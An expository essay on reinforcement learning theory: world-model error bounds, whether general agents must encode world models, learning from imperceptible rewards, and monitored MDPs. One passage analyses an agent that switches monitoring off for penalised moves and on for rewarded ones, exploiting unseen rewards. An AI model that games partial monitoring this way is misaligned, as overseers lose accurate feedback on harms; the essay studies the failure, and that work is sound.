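Over long horizons this bound is too pessimistic. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that it counts the same probability as misplaced again and again, until the total exceeds 100%. Their own bound is

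$$H - (1-\epsilon_R)\,\frac{2}{\epsilon_T}\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{\epsilon_T}{2}\right)^H\right].$$

They also give an example that reaches the worst case. In vaccine terms, suppose each step with a working fridge has utility 1. The model predicts that the fridge will run forever, but it has a 1% chance per step of failing for good. Over 100 steps, the model predicts a total utility of 100, while the true expected total is 63.4. The table gives the two bounds for an error of this size, with no error in utility.

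| Steps | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound | Their bound as a share of the maximum utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 4% |
| 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 | 90% |

A 1% error in utility alone would change the total by at most 1% of the maximum, however long the run.

The lemma compares how a single policy performs in the model and in the world. If the agent uses the model to choose its policy, its loss can be up to twice the lemma's bound, because the model may overestimate the value of the chosen policy and underestimate the value of the best one. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) notes that better analysis cannot improve a tight bound, so further gains have to come from changing the model's training objective.

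### When the valued variable is hard to see

The lemma can also apply to an agent that cannot see the state. Silver and Veness prove that every policy has the same value in a POMDP as in a fully observed process whose states are the agent's histories. There, $\epsilon_T$ measures errors in predicting the next observation, and $\epsilon_R$ measures errors in the expected utility given the history. Training a model to predict observations reduces only $\epsilon_T$. The vaccine agent that remembers only the box's colour has $\epsilon_T = 0$, but its estimate of the utility of shipping can be badly wrong.

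An agent with a state-based utility function is especially vulnerable to this problem, because the variable it values may have little effect on what it observes. Suppose the only sign of that variable is an object that takes up four of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 by 64 image. A model can leave out the object, which is about 0.1% of the image, and still reconstruct the other 99.9%. The problem is worse for the paperclip maximiser from earlier, because its screen never displays the number of paperclips.

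In *R2-Dreamer*, Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) tested this by shrinking the important objects in five simulated control tasks. In one, the target a robot arm has to reach was a third of its usual size, and in another, the ball the agent has to catch in a cup was a twelfth of its usual size. They compared several agents, including DreamerV3, a leading agent that learns by reconstructing whole images. Their own agent doesn't reconstruct images. It learns latent states that match a compact encoding of each image, and its training discourages different parts of the latent state from carrying the same information. It performed about as well as the others on the standard tasks and much better on the tasks with tiny objects.

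Another approach is to filter the image first. In *TaskSense*, Islam and Huber (2026) train a network to select the parts of each image that matter, and the world model reconstructs only those. The selection must contain enough information for another network to guess the agent's last action. They tested this on six tasks, with either plain backgrounds or a random video frame behind the scene at each step. With the random backgrounds, TaskSense averaged a return of 490, compared with 397 for DreamerV3. With plain backgrounds, it averaged 708, compared with 777 for DreamerV3, so filtering seems to hurt performance when there is little to filter out.

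TaskSense assumes that whatever reveals the agent's actions is also what matters for its task, and Islam and Huber acknowledge that this can be false. In one task, the network learned to focus on a simulated cheetah's legs, which is reasonable if the aim is to run. But if a robot's goal is for a distant patient to recover, what matters is the patient's health, which doesn't reveal the robot's last action as its legs do.

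Training a model on reward has the opposite weakness. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm et al., 2020) argues that an agent with limited capacity should learn only what it needs for planning. It counts two models as equivalent if both give the same Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and value functions, even if they differ otherwise. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, is the best-known example of this approach. Its model learns to predict rewards, values and the program's choice of moves, and nothing in its training requires the latent states to describe the board. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that such a model can be adequate for some policies and still fail as a model of the environment.

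In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained MuZero agents on two simple control problems and the Atari game Breakout, then used the agents' models to predict the returns of various policies. The models were generally too inaccurate for this, and their predictions got worse as the policies moved further from those that had generated the training data. MuZero still benefited from planning, partly because its search favours moves that its policy already makes likely, and the model is more accurate for those moves. The model would be less useful for planning behaviour very different from the current policy.

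Models trained only through reward have odd gaps. *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (2019) describes a car-racing model that tended to ignore the car's forward motion unless a turn was in view, which did little harm to the agent's driving. *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021) discusses a more serious failure when reward stays at zero for a long time. The representation can collapse because a latent state containing no information predicts those zeros perfectly.

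One compromise is to train the model on both observations and reward, as is done with recurrent state-space models. This helps a state-based agent only if the reward in training tracks the variable the agent values. Otherwise, the model learns whatever predicts the reward.

People can also name the important variables themselves. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) have a large language model write the world model as a computer program. They give it ten recorded runs and a list of the variables that make up a state, such as the agent's position and the object it is carrying, but not the true hidden states. The language model repeatedly revises the program, guided by a score for how well the program's estimates of the hidden states explain the observations. The resulting agents were competitive with DreamerV3 agents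 that had up to 330 times as many episodes of experience.

Naming a variable in a model does not ensure that the model tracks it correctly. Six and colleagues normally score a program only on its fit to observations. Errors in predicted reward then affect the program only indirectly, as examples of mistakes for the language model to fix. For the game MineSweeper, they added reward prediction to the score.

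### What counts as a world model

Researchers disagree about how much a model must contain to be a "world model". Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous" and uses it for any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment and supports understanding, prediction or decisions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* defines it as a compressed model of how the physical world changes, built with finite computing resources. According to the paper, the model should first identify hidden causes, then use prediction to test and refine that understanding. A video generator can produce realistic futures without identifying those causes.

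Kim judges a latent state by its purpose rather than by how much information it keeps. Details that help reconstruct an image may waste capacity that the agent needs for control. This fits the mixed results of TaskSense, and it means a high prediction score is weak evidence that a model suits a particular goal.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) proposes a stricter test. The network's computation must pass through a representation of the process that generated its data, and the fact that it does so must not follow trivially from the data or the task. MuZero's training does not require its model to meet this test. In the paper's example, a robot vacuum cleaner's network converts camera images into the robot's position on a floor plan, then uses that position to control the motors. The floor plan can omit almost everything about the room and still count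 as a world model. However, a robot whose utility depended on a clean carpet would need a different model, because the floor plan has no variable for dirt.

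## Does pursuing goals about the world require a world model?

The agents described so far predict what their actions will do before choosing one. An agent might instead react directly to what it senses. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from a loop of perceiving and acting, without any explicit representation of the surroundings.

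Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, grant that later work has largely supported Brooks. "Model-free" agents, which learn a policy without an explicit world model, now handle a wide range of tasks. But the paper proves that any agent that is good at enough different goals, over enough steps, must have a policy that encodes an accurate model of its environment.

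### The theorem

The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, where some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions and sees the full state at every step.

The agent's policy takes a goal as an extra input, so an experimenter can give the same agent different goals and watch what it does. The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states immediately, at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues combine these into sequences, which the agent must complete in order, and into either-or goals, which it achieves by completing any one of several sequences. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

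For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible policy. If the best policy would succeed half the time and $\delta$ is 0.2, the agent must succeed at least 40% of the time. The failure rate $\delta$ is therefore a limit on regret as a proportion of the best policy's probability of success.

Let $P$ be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat P$ of this probability, with

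$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P$ is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, the error is at most 0.1 for goals of depth 51 and 0.01 for goals of depth 5,001. If $\delta = 0.9$, so that the agent has only a tenth of the best success rate, the maximum error is only about three times as large. Even this agent must therefore have an accurate model if it maintains that rate on very deep goals.

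The guarantee is much weaker for rare events, which matters if the event is a disaster. If $P$ is 0.001, a perfect agent at depth 51 has an error bound of 0.0063, so treating the event as impossible is consistent with the theorem. At depth 5,001, the bound is still more than half of $P$.

### How an either-or choice reveals a probability

Suppose a vaccine fridge sometimes cuts out, and a robot can press a switch that restarts it with probability 0.3. An experimenter who doesn't know this probability gives the robot an either-or goal about its next 20 presses while the fridge is off. If the robot first turns left, it succeeds when the switch works at most $k$ times. If it first turns right, it succeeds when the switch works more than $k$ times. The turn only determines which outcome counts as success.

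The switch works at most 5 times with probability 42%, and at most 6 times with probability 61%, so a perfect robot turns right for every $k$ up to 5 and left for every $k$ from 6 upwards. The experimenter sees the change at 6, divides by 20 and gets 0.3. The estimate won't always be exact, but the change always comes at the median number of successes, which is within one of $20P$. The experimenter only needs to see the first turn for each $k$, so the robot never has to press the switch.

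The estimate is less precise if the robot is less reliable. With $\delta = 0.5$, it may bet on the less likely outcome if that outcome is at least half as likely as the other. The change could then come at 5, 6 or 7, giving an estimate between 0.25 and 0.35. Goals with more presses narrow this range, because the proportion of successes becomes more predictable.

Because every state is assumed to be reachable, the robot can always get back to the right state and try again. There is no deadline, so it eventually completes all 20 presses, and its chance of success depends only on $P$ and its opening turn. Each press takes two sub-goals, one for pressing the switch and one for the outcome, and the opening turn adds one more, so the goal has depth 41.

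These goals are long to write out in full, because 20 presses have over a million possible sequences of successes and failures. Richens and colleagues also used a simpler kind, in which the agent chooses between getting one result several times in a row and getting the opposite result several times in a row. The robot from the example would bet on the switch working once rather than failing four times in a row, since 0.3 is greater than $0.7^4 = 0.24$. But it would bet on three failures in a row rather than one success, since $0.7^3 = 0.34$ is greater than 0.3. These two choices show that $P$ is between 0.276 and 0.318. Santiago Cifuentes proves in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that such goals are enough to recover every transition probability, and that the error shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$, which is faster than the $1/\sqrt{n}$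 of the original bound.

Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Richens and colleagues address the remaining case, deriving a world model from a policy and its goals.

Leonard Savage had already proved that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs, but those beliefs may be false. Richens and colleagues recover the true probabilities because they assume that the agent actually succeeds. If they assume only that it does well according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate.

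### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested the simpler procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
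|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Each of these agents failed completely at some goals, so none met the conditions for the theorem's guarantee. The procedure still worked fairly well, and the error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the greatest depth at which an agent's average regret stayed within 0.04.

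*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) helps to explain this success with a version of the theorem that limits only the average regret over a set of goals. In this version, deeper goals no longer guarantee an arbitrarily accurate model, because the bound on the average error stays above the average regret however deep the goals are.

The experiment is weak evidence against Brooks because its agents were model-based. Each learned an explicit model and planned with it, and the procedure recovered that model from the agent's choices alone. Increasing the depth from 50 to 600 barely reduced the error, probably because the remaining error came from the agent's own model. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times, and an estimate of a 20% probability from 100 tries is off by about 0.03 on average. The experiment therefore shows that extraction works,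 but not that a model-free agent acquires a model.

### Why the agent needs many goals and many steps

An agent that cares only about the next step doesn't need a world model. To act optimally, it only has to know which action is most likely to bring about each possible goal. A caregiver who only wants the baby to be sated at the next step has to know that feeding is the best action, but doesn't need to know that a sated baby has a 10% chance of becoming hungry.

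Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an optimal agent of this kind cannot be used to narrow down any single transition probability. Whatever the agent chooses, its choices would also be optimal in a world where all actions have the same effects, and in that world the probability could be anything from 0 to 1. We can still infer comparisons from the agent's choices, such as that feeding is at least as good as singing, but these are not enough to simulate the world.

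According to Richens and colleagues, the "good regulator theorem", which Conant and Ashby published in 1970, shows that under strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Many people take the theorem to show that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, but a deterministic policy could be to take the same action in every state, which is hardly a model of the system.

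Success at a single goal also reveals little about the world, even over many steps. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy for one reward function gives information about the world equal to the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions. In the world from the experiment, this is $20 \times \log_2 5$, or about 46 bits, the most a policy can carry when it assigns one of five actions to each of 20 states. By comparison, a full model of that world has 2,000 transition probabilities.

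This limits what the theorem implies for an agent with a fixed utility function. The paperclip maximiser has one goal, and nobody can ask it to restart a fridge or bet on a switch. In a complicated world, it would probably have to achieve many different sub-goals to make paperclips, and it might then need a broad world model. But that conclusion depends on what making paperclips involves, which the theorem doesn't cover.

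### When the state is hidden

So far the agent could see the state. Cifuentes drops this assumption, along with the assumption that the policy is deterministic.

The result is weaker if the agent can choose randomly. The proof then requires $\delta$ to be below one half, because a robot that turned left or right by tossing a coin would succeed at least half as often as the best policy while revealing nothing. The error bound also grows, from 0.13 to 0.28 for $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.4$ and goals of depth 51. But it still shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper, so an agent cannot avoid encoding a model just by randomising.

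Hiding the state does not weaken the bound any further. Suppose the robot can't tell whether the fridge is running. It can turn left or right and then act at random forever. It will eventually press the switch 20 times while the fridge is off, and each of those presses works with probability 0.3 whether or not the robot notices. No policy can do better, so only the first turn matters. To turn the right way for every $k$, the robot has to act as if it knows how often the switch works.

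Cifuentes calls this result "somewhat counterintuitive", since it holds even if every state looks the same and the agent can never tell where it is. The result depends heavily on the choice of goals. The optimal policy moves almost entirely at random, so the agent only has to work out which outcome is more likely, not how to find its way around. It may also succeed without realising it. Cifuentes warns that the theorem might fail if slow success counted for less, because random movement would then no longer be optimal.

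The goals must also be about the real states. If they were about what the robot observes, and its display were always blank, no action would affect what it sees. Every policy would then be equally good, and an optimal robot wouldn't need to know anything about the fridge or the switch.

Goals about hidden states can therefore require knowledge that goals about observations don't. This partly supports the idea that an agent with a state-based utility function needs a model of the hidden world. However, the theorem assumes that the agent succeeds. It doesn't explain how a robot with a blank display could have learned that the switch works 30% of the time.

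### What goals about observations require

Cifuentes left open what one can recover from an agent whose goals are about observations. Nayebi studies this question by giving the agent bets. Each bet specifies a sequence of actions and a set of possible observations, and the agent predicts whether the actions will lead to one of those observations.

Suppose the true probability is 90%. An agent that bets the wrong way succeeds 10% of the time instead of 90%, which is a regret of 89%. An agent with an average regret of 1% on bets like this one can therefore bet the wrong way only about 1% of the time. It must have some way of predicting what it will observe, at least when the probability is far from 50%.

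The agent must also remember what matters for those predictions. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an event has a 90% chance of coming next after one and a 10% chance after the other. An agent whose memory is the same after both must bet the same way, so its average regret over the two is at least 44%. An agent with low regret therefore needs a memory that distinguishes such histories. This memory serves some of the functions of a belief state, even though nobody designed the agent to have one.

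But good betting doesn't require exact probabilities. Nayebi constructs a small world with four hidden states. The agent starts in one of two that look alike, and from the next step on it sees only 0s or only 1s, depending on where it started. The best bets are the same whether the probability of 0 is 60% or 90%, so you can't tell which it is from the bets. Nayebi solves this by having the agent choose between betting on an event and entering a lottery with known odds, and repeating the choice with different odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an agent that always chooses optimally, the typical error in the recovered probability is at most 0.05.

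Even this procedure recovers only the probabilities of future observations. Different hidden processes can produce the same observations, so bets about observations can't distinguish between them. The paperclip maximiser could win every bet about its screen and still have a poor idea of how many paperclips there are. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

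### A model that the agent may never use

An experimenter may be able to extract a model from a policy even if the agent never consults one. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem establishes only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

An experimenter could extract a good world model from an agent that only looks up its next move and never predicts anything. The world in the experiment has 2,000 possible combinations of state, action and next state. For goals with 50 attempts, the proof needs the agent's opening move at 50 values of $k$ for each combination, or 100,000 entries, each "left" or "right". Suppose an engineer copies these entries from a perfect planner into a lookup table, then adds a second table giving the best action for getting from any state to any other. The resulting agent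 does everything the proof requires at this depth, but it would fail the stricter test for a world model described earlier.

No table could cover every goal, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. An agent that was good at all of them would have to compute its answers, and using a world model is an obvious way to do that. This makes it plausible that very general agents use their models, but whether trained networks do so is a question about their internal workings.

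An extracted model also leaves some questions about cause and effect unanswered. Nayebi describes two worlds that can be pictured as a lamp with two buttons, each of which lights the lamp half the time. In the first world, a hidden coin toss decides whether the lamp lights, whichever button is pressed, while in the second the toss decides which button will light it. If the agent presses one button and the lamp lights, the other button would also have lit it in the first world but not in the second. The transition probabilities are identical, so we cannot tell from the policy which world the agent is in, and the difference does not matter to an agent that ranks actions only by the states it predicts.

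Brooks's position is compatible with much of this. A historical review of his 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation*, which shares the paper's title, quotes his later remark that critics often took the paper to advocate "absolutely no representation". It also quotes him on traditional AI, which he said had come to assume that an agent needs an objective model of the world, made up of separate objects that the agent identifies and tracks over time. The theorem doesn't require a model of that kind, and the lookup-table agent doesn't have one.

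Richens and colleagues answer Brooks by questioning part of the appeal of model-free agents, which is that they seem to avoid the difficult task of learning how the world works. If every sufficiently general agent has to learn this anyway, that advantage disappears, and designers might as well build in an explicit model, which makes planning easier and lets the agent learn from less data. This is a good reply to the claim that an agent can be general without learning about its environment, but it doesn't refute the claim that an agent can act well without consulting an explicit model.

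Many ordinary goals don't require this knowledge. If the robot only has to get the fridge running eventually, it can press the switch whenever the fridge is off. This works for any restart probability above zero, so the robot doesn't need to know the probability. The probability matters when the robot has to commit in advance, as the maintenance robot does when it chooses between attempting a repair and fetching an engineer. Costs and deadlines make such choices common.

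Looking again also helps only with what the agent can see. A robot that can see the fridge can look at it to decide when to press the switch, but one that can't has to rely on memory and prediction, or keep pressing forever.

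## Can an agent learn to serve a goal whose success it never sees?

Suppose a robot controls a fridge in a locked room. At each step it presses one of two buttons. One keeps the fridge on until the next step, for a reward of 1, and the other keeps it off, for a reward of 0. The robot doesn't know which is which, and its display is always blank. It can't do lasting damage, because it can press the other button at the next step. But it will know no more after a million presses than it did at the start.

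*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) uses an example of this form to show that learning can be impossible even for an agent that knows its reward function and can undo every mistake. The two hypotheses about the buttons predict the same observations but require opposite actions.

In Kosoy's version, the starting state has a reward of 1/2. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that gives the two hypotheses equal probability expects a total discounted reward of 50, whichever button it presses. A robot that knew the right button would get 99.5. The regret is 49.5, about half the informed robot's total, and making the robot more patient doesn't reduce that share. In a learnable problem, the share would approach zero as $\gamma$ approached 1, because the agent would have longer to benefit from what it had learned.

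Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value, as in the belief MDP, conceals the problem. The expected reward is 1/2 at every step, which gives the correct expected total of 50 for every policy. But the informed robot now also gets 1/2 per step, because the new reward depends on the beliefs of a robot that doesn't know which button works. Its total is also 50, so the regret appears to be zero even though the uninformed robot has learned nothing.

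The robot can still act sensibly on its initial beliefs. If it was 80% confident in the left button, it should press left forever, for an expected reward of 0.8 per step. But it can't learn from experience to do better. Similarly, the robot in the last section couldn't have learned from its blank display how often its switch worked.

### Rewards tied to observable consequences

Kosoy thinks the problem is that the model gives different rewards to two states that no experiment could tell apart. This is worse than not seeing the reward. Kosoy describes Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. She will probably never see the result, but people in Africa exist and someone can measure how they are doing. The robot is more like a person who values the condition of a Flying Spaghetti Monster that has no observable effects.

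Kosoy therefore defines states by their observable consequences. An "instrumental state" gives the probability of each next observation after every possible sequence of future actions and observations. If two states in a model give the same probabilities under every policy, they are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. In the fridge example, "on" and "off" are the same instrumental state. If there are two actions and two possible observations, an instrumental state that covers only one step is a point in a square. Its coordinates are the probabilities of one of the observations after each action. The full instrumental state covers all future steps. Instrumental states don't depend on what a model calls its states, so a reward function defined on them applies to any model.

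The reward function must also be continuous and affine. "Affine" means that the reward of a mixture is the average of the rewards:

$$R(p\,\theta + (1-p)\,\theta') = p\,R(\theta) + (1-p)\,R(\theta'),$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are instrumental states and $p$ is a probability.

The earlier vaccine lamp, which is green for 90% of good batches and 20% of spoiled ones, illustrates the reason. Suppose that a good batch has a reward of 1 and a spoiled one −2, that the lamp works only once per batch, and that the agent can observe nothing else about the batch. If a coin toss decides which kind the agent gets, the lamp is green 55% of the time and the expected reward is −0.5. Suppose there is also a third kind of batch that always has a 55% chance of green. No experiment could distinguish it from the coin toss, so it must have a reward of −0.5 too, because any other number would make the reward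 depend on something unobservable again.

Continuity means that two states whose predictions nearly match for long enough must have nearly the same reward. For example, an agent can't give a special reward to a state in which an alarm will never sound, because a state in which the alarm first sounds after a billion steps has the same predictions until then.

Kosoy proves that a reward function is continuous and affine exactly when some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of it. The experiment consists of a policy that is certain to stop eventually in any environment and a rule that gives the resulting history a score within fixed limits.

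For the vaccine, the experiment is to look at the lamp once and score green as 1.43 and red as −2.86. A good batch then scores an average of 0.9 × 1.43 − 0.1 × 2.86 = 1, and a spoiled one averages 0.2 × 1.43 − 0.8 × 2.86 = −2. These averages equal the true utilities of the two outcomes, although no individual score does.

The estimate is for the state that existed when the experiment began, so it doesn't matter if the experiment destroys what the agent values. Kosoy illustrates this with a paperclip maximiser and a closed box. Levers on the outside move mechanical arms inside, which can bend scrap metal into paperclips, while mice run around inside and damage things. The agent hears sounds that hint at what is happening. It can also open a shutter to look, but this disables the levers and makes the arms thrash about and ruin the metal. To have any paperclips, the agent must keep the shutter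 closed most of the time. It can spoil a few batches to learn what the levers do, then make paperclips that it never sees.

### What the agent needs in order to learn

Kosoy proves a regret bound for a simpler case, in which the agent sees the state but doesn't know the state's reward. For example, a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight can see which balls are gold, but it doesn't know whether gold is heavier than silver until it runs an experiment.

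The agent starts with a probability distribution over possible environments. It picks one at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, pauses to run the reward experiment, and repeats. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, its regret per step is at most

$$C\,\sqrt[3]{(\tau + t_{\text{est}})\,(D_1+1)\,(D_2+1)\,(1-\gamma)\ln\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}},$$

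where $C$ is a constant. The quantity $\tau$ is the largest long-run advantage of starting in one state rather than another. It has to be finite, which rules out traps, meaning mistakes that permanently reduce what the agent can achieve. The experiment's expected length must also be limited, and $t_{\text{est}}$ is its largest value. $D_1$ and $D_2$ measure how varied the possible reward functions are.

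Learning is slower than with visible rewards, where the bound has a square root instead of a cube root. Ignoring the logarithm, a horizon 1,000 times longer reduces the bound by a factor of 10, compared with about 32 for visible rewards. A rough calculation shows where the cube root comes from. If an agent uses $m$ of its $N$ steps for experiments, it loses about $m$ in reward. Its estimates are then off by about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so it loses up to $N/\sqrt{m}$ more over the remaining steps. The total loss is smallest when $m$ is around $N^{2/3}$, which makes the loss per step around $N^{-1/3}$. An agent that sees its rewards doesn't face this trade-off in the same form, because it also learns while collecting reward.

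The bound doesn't cover the paperclip box, where the state itself is hidden, and Kosoy left that case for later work. Even in the simpler case, the formula gives only the term that dominates in the long run. Another term depends on how varied the possible transition probabilities are, and Kosoy warns that this could be very large in realistic models.

### What the remedy rules out

An agent with an instrumental reward function can't care about anything that could never make an observable difference. This limit is harmless in the case of the Flying Spaghetti Monster, but people seem to care about some things that they could never observe, even indirectly. Someone might want a stranger's last hours to have been peaceful, even if no evidence of them remains.

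Kosoy also considers a broader class of reward functions, which depend on the agent's history as well as the instrumental state. With these, an agent can value past events that it remembers, though if it forgets its history, it may never be able to estimate the reward again. But every policy is optimal for some function in this class, so we cannot infer anything about an agent's behaviour from the fact that it maximises one of them. For this reason, Kosoy suggests that the narrower class is a better model of goal-directed behaviour.

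Self-sacrifice is a harder case. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of a bodyguard robot that can save someone only by blocking bullets with its own body. The theory assumes that actions and observations continue forever, so it needs a way to represent death. If it uses the obvious one, a special observation that the agent receives at every step after it dies, then all the ways of being dead are the same instrumental state, with the same reward. Once the robot is dead, its reward is therefore the same whether the person was saved or killed.

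One workaround is to suppose that a dead agent becomes a "ghost", which still observes the world but can't affect it. The robot could then prefer futures in which its ghost would see the person alive. Kosoy considers this approach too fragile to guarantee sensible behaviour.

Another option is to give up on learnability and allow unobservable rewards. The robot would maximise expected utility under its initial beliefs, updated by what it observes. This handles self-sacrifice easily, but it no longer guarantees that the robot will do well in its actual environment. Kosoy prefers to give the agent an adviser who knows which irreversible actions are safe and can make those decisions for it. Kosoy thought a regret bound was plausible for this arrangement but had not proved one.

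I find the restriction reasonable for learning and too strong for wanting.

 An agent can have goals that fail Kosoy's conditions, but it can serve them only as well as its initial beliefs allow.

### When the reward is sometimes visible

Kosoy's agent has to infer rewards from its own experiments. In many practical problems, a person or a sensor measures the reward, but only some of the time. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors around the home. Spilling water is just as bad when the owner is out and nobody complains.

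In their model, the agent sees the state of the environment, and a second process, called the monitor, determines whether it also sees the reward. The monitor has its own states, such as whether the owner is at home, and can impose its own penalties. The agent must maximise the total reward, including the part it doesn't see. This reverses the usual POMDP, in which the state is hidden.

The agent has to decide how to treat a reward it doesn't see, and treating it as zero can be disastrous. In one example, an agent moves between three places, A, B and C, and can switch monitoring on or off for each move. Going from B to A gives a reward of −10, and coming back gives 2. Going from B to C gives −1, and coming back gives 1. If the agent counts unseen rewards as zero, it goes back and forth between B and A, with monitoring off on the way to A and on for the way back. It believes it gains 2 on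 each round trip, when it actually loses 8.

Parisi and colleagues compared five learning algorithms on three small grids. One treated missing rewards as zero and walked through penalty squares when monitoring was off. Another ignored every step without a visible reward and learned to find its way only while monitored. Two kept separate value estimates for the environment and the monitor, and each failed on one of the grids. Only the fifth found the best policy on all three. It kept an average of the rewards it had seen for each action in each environment state, and used that average whenever the reward was missing. Because the average didn't depend on the monitor's state, the agent rated penalty squares as bad whether monitoring was on or off.

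Parisi and colleagues prove that this method eventually finds an optimal policy if the agent can reach every state from every other, every reward is visible in some circumstances, and the monitor shows either the true reward or nothing.

The agent must also accept penalties in order to see rewards. Many learning algorithms explore through optimism, which means they treat an untested option as excellent until an observed reward shows otherwise. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, show how this can fail. An agent in a corridor has a small coin nearby and a large one further away, and it can see what a coin is worth only after pressing a button that carries a penalty. The optimistic agent rates both coins as excellent, so it takes the nearer one and skips the button. Because it never sees the reward, it never corrects its estimate and takes the small coin forever. Their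 algorithm, Directed-E², avoids this by regularly seeking out the combination of state and action it has tried least.

### Assuming the worst

An agent may never be able to observe some rewards. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent can never observe what happens on the left, so no amount of experience will reveal the best choice. The paper therefore aims for the policy that would be best if every unobservable reward were as low as possible, which in this example means taking the gold.

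An agent that treated every unseen reward as the lowest possible from the beginning would never look for rewards that were merely hard to see. The algorithm therefore alternates between episodes in which the agent tries to see new rewards and episodes in which it makes that assumption and tries to earn as much as it can. When the agent is looking for new rewards, it gradually tries an action less often if repeated attempts reveal nothing. In both kinds of episode, it plans with a learned model of the environment and the monitor.

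Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of this worst-case optimum at all but a limited number of steps. Ignoring logarithms, that number is proportional to

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H}{\varepsilon^3\,(1-\gamma)^5\,\rho},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the maximum length of an episode, and $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. If the monitor works 5% of the time instead of always, the bound is 20 times larger. The paper also shows that the dependence on $1/\rho$ is essentially unavoidable.

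The algorithm clearly beat Directed-E² on 43 of 48 benchmarks and matched it on the other five. On a grid where the monitor worked only 5% of the time, it learned the worst-case optimal policy. It needed about 30% fewer steps when it was given a model of the monitor in advance. All the problems were small, because the algorithm has to count how often it has tried each action in each state.

Pessimism also had an advantage on that grid because the squares whose rewards were never visible did have the lowest possible reward. Elsewhere it could lead to bad decisions. If Alice could never get any evidence of what her donations did, she would assume under this rule that they did as much harm as possible, and she would keep her money.

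### Guessing what the reward would be

People usually handle unseen outcomes by comparing them with similar ones they have seen. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) gives a simulated plant-watering robot this ability by replacing the table of average rewards with a neural network. Even the simplest version of the robot's room has more than $10^{21}$ states, far too many for a table.

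In one experiment, the robot could see its rewards only in the left half of the room. Under the earlier theory, this problem is unsolvable, because the robot's experience is equally consistent with a world where watering plants on the right does harm. But the network predicted that plants on the right were like plants on the left, and the robot learned to water both almost equally well.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling then added cacti to the right half and penalized the robot for watering them, though it never saw the penalty. The cacti looked different to the robot, but it watered them about as often as the other plants. Its success in the first experiment had depended on an assumption that happened to be true, and it could not have learned from its experience that the assumption was now false.

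They tried to reduce such errors by training 500 reward networks from different random starting points. The networks tend to give similar reward estimates for familiar things and different estimates for unfamiliar ones. At each stage of training, the cautious robot sampled ten networks and improved its policy according to the most pessimistic one. In a new garden, it could see the results of watering ordinary plants and cacti on the left, and it met unfamiliar plants on the right. A robot with a single network watered one unfamiliar type about four times per episode, and the cautious robot watered it about a fifth as often. The cautious robot also watered ordinary plants more often than the other robot, so it hadn't simply become reluctant to water anything. This method is much less drastic than assuming the worst about everything unseen, but it works only if the networks' estimates differ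 where they are likely to be wrong.

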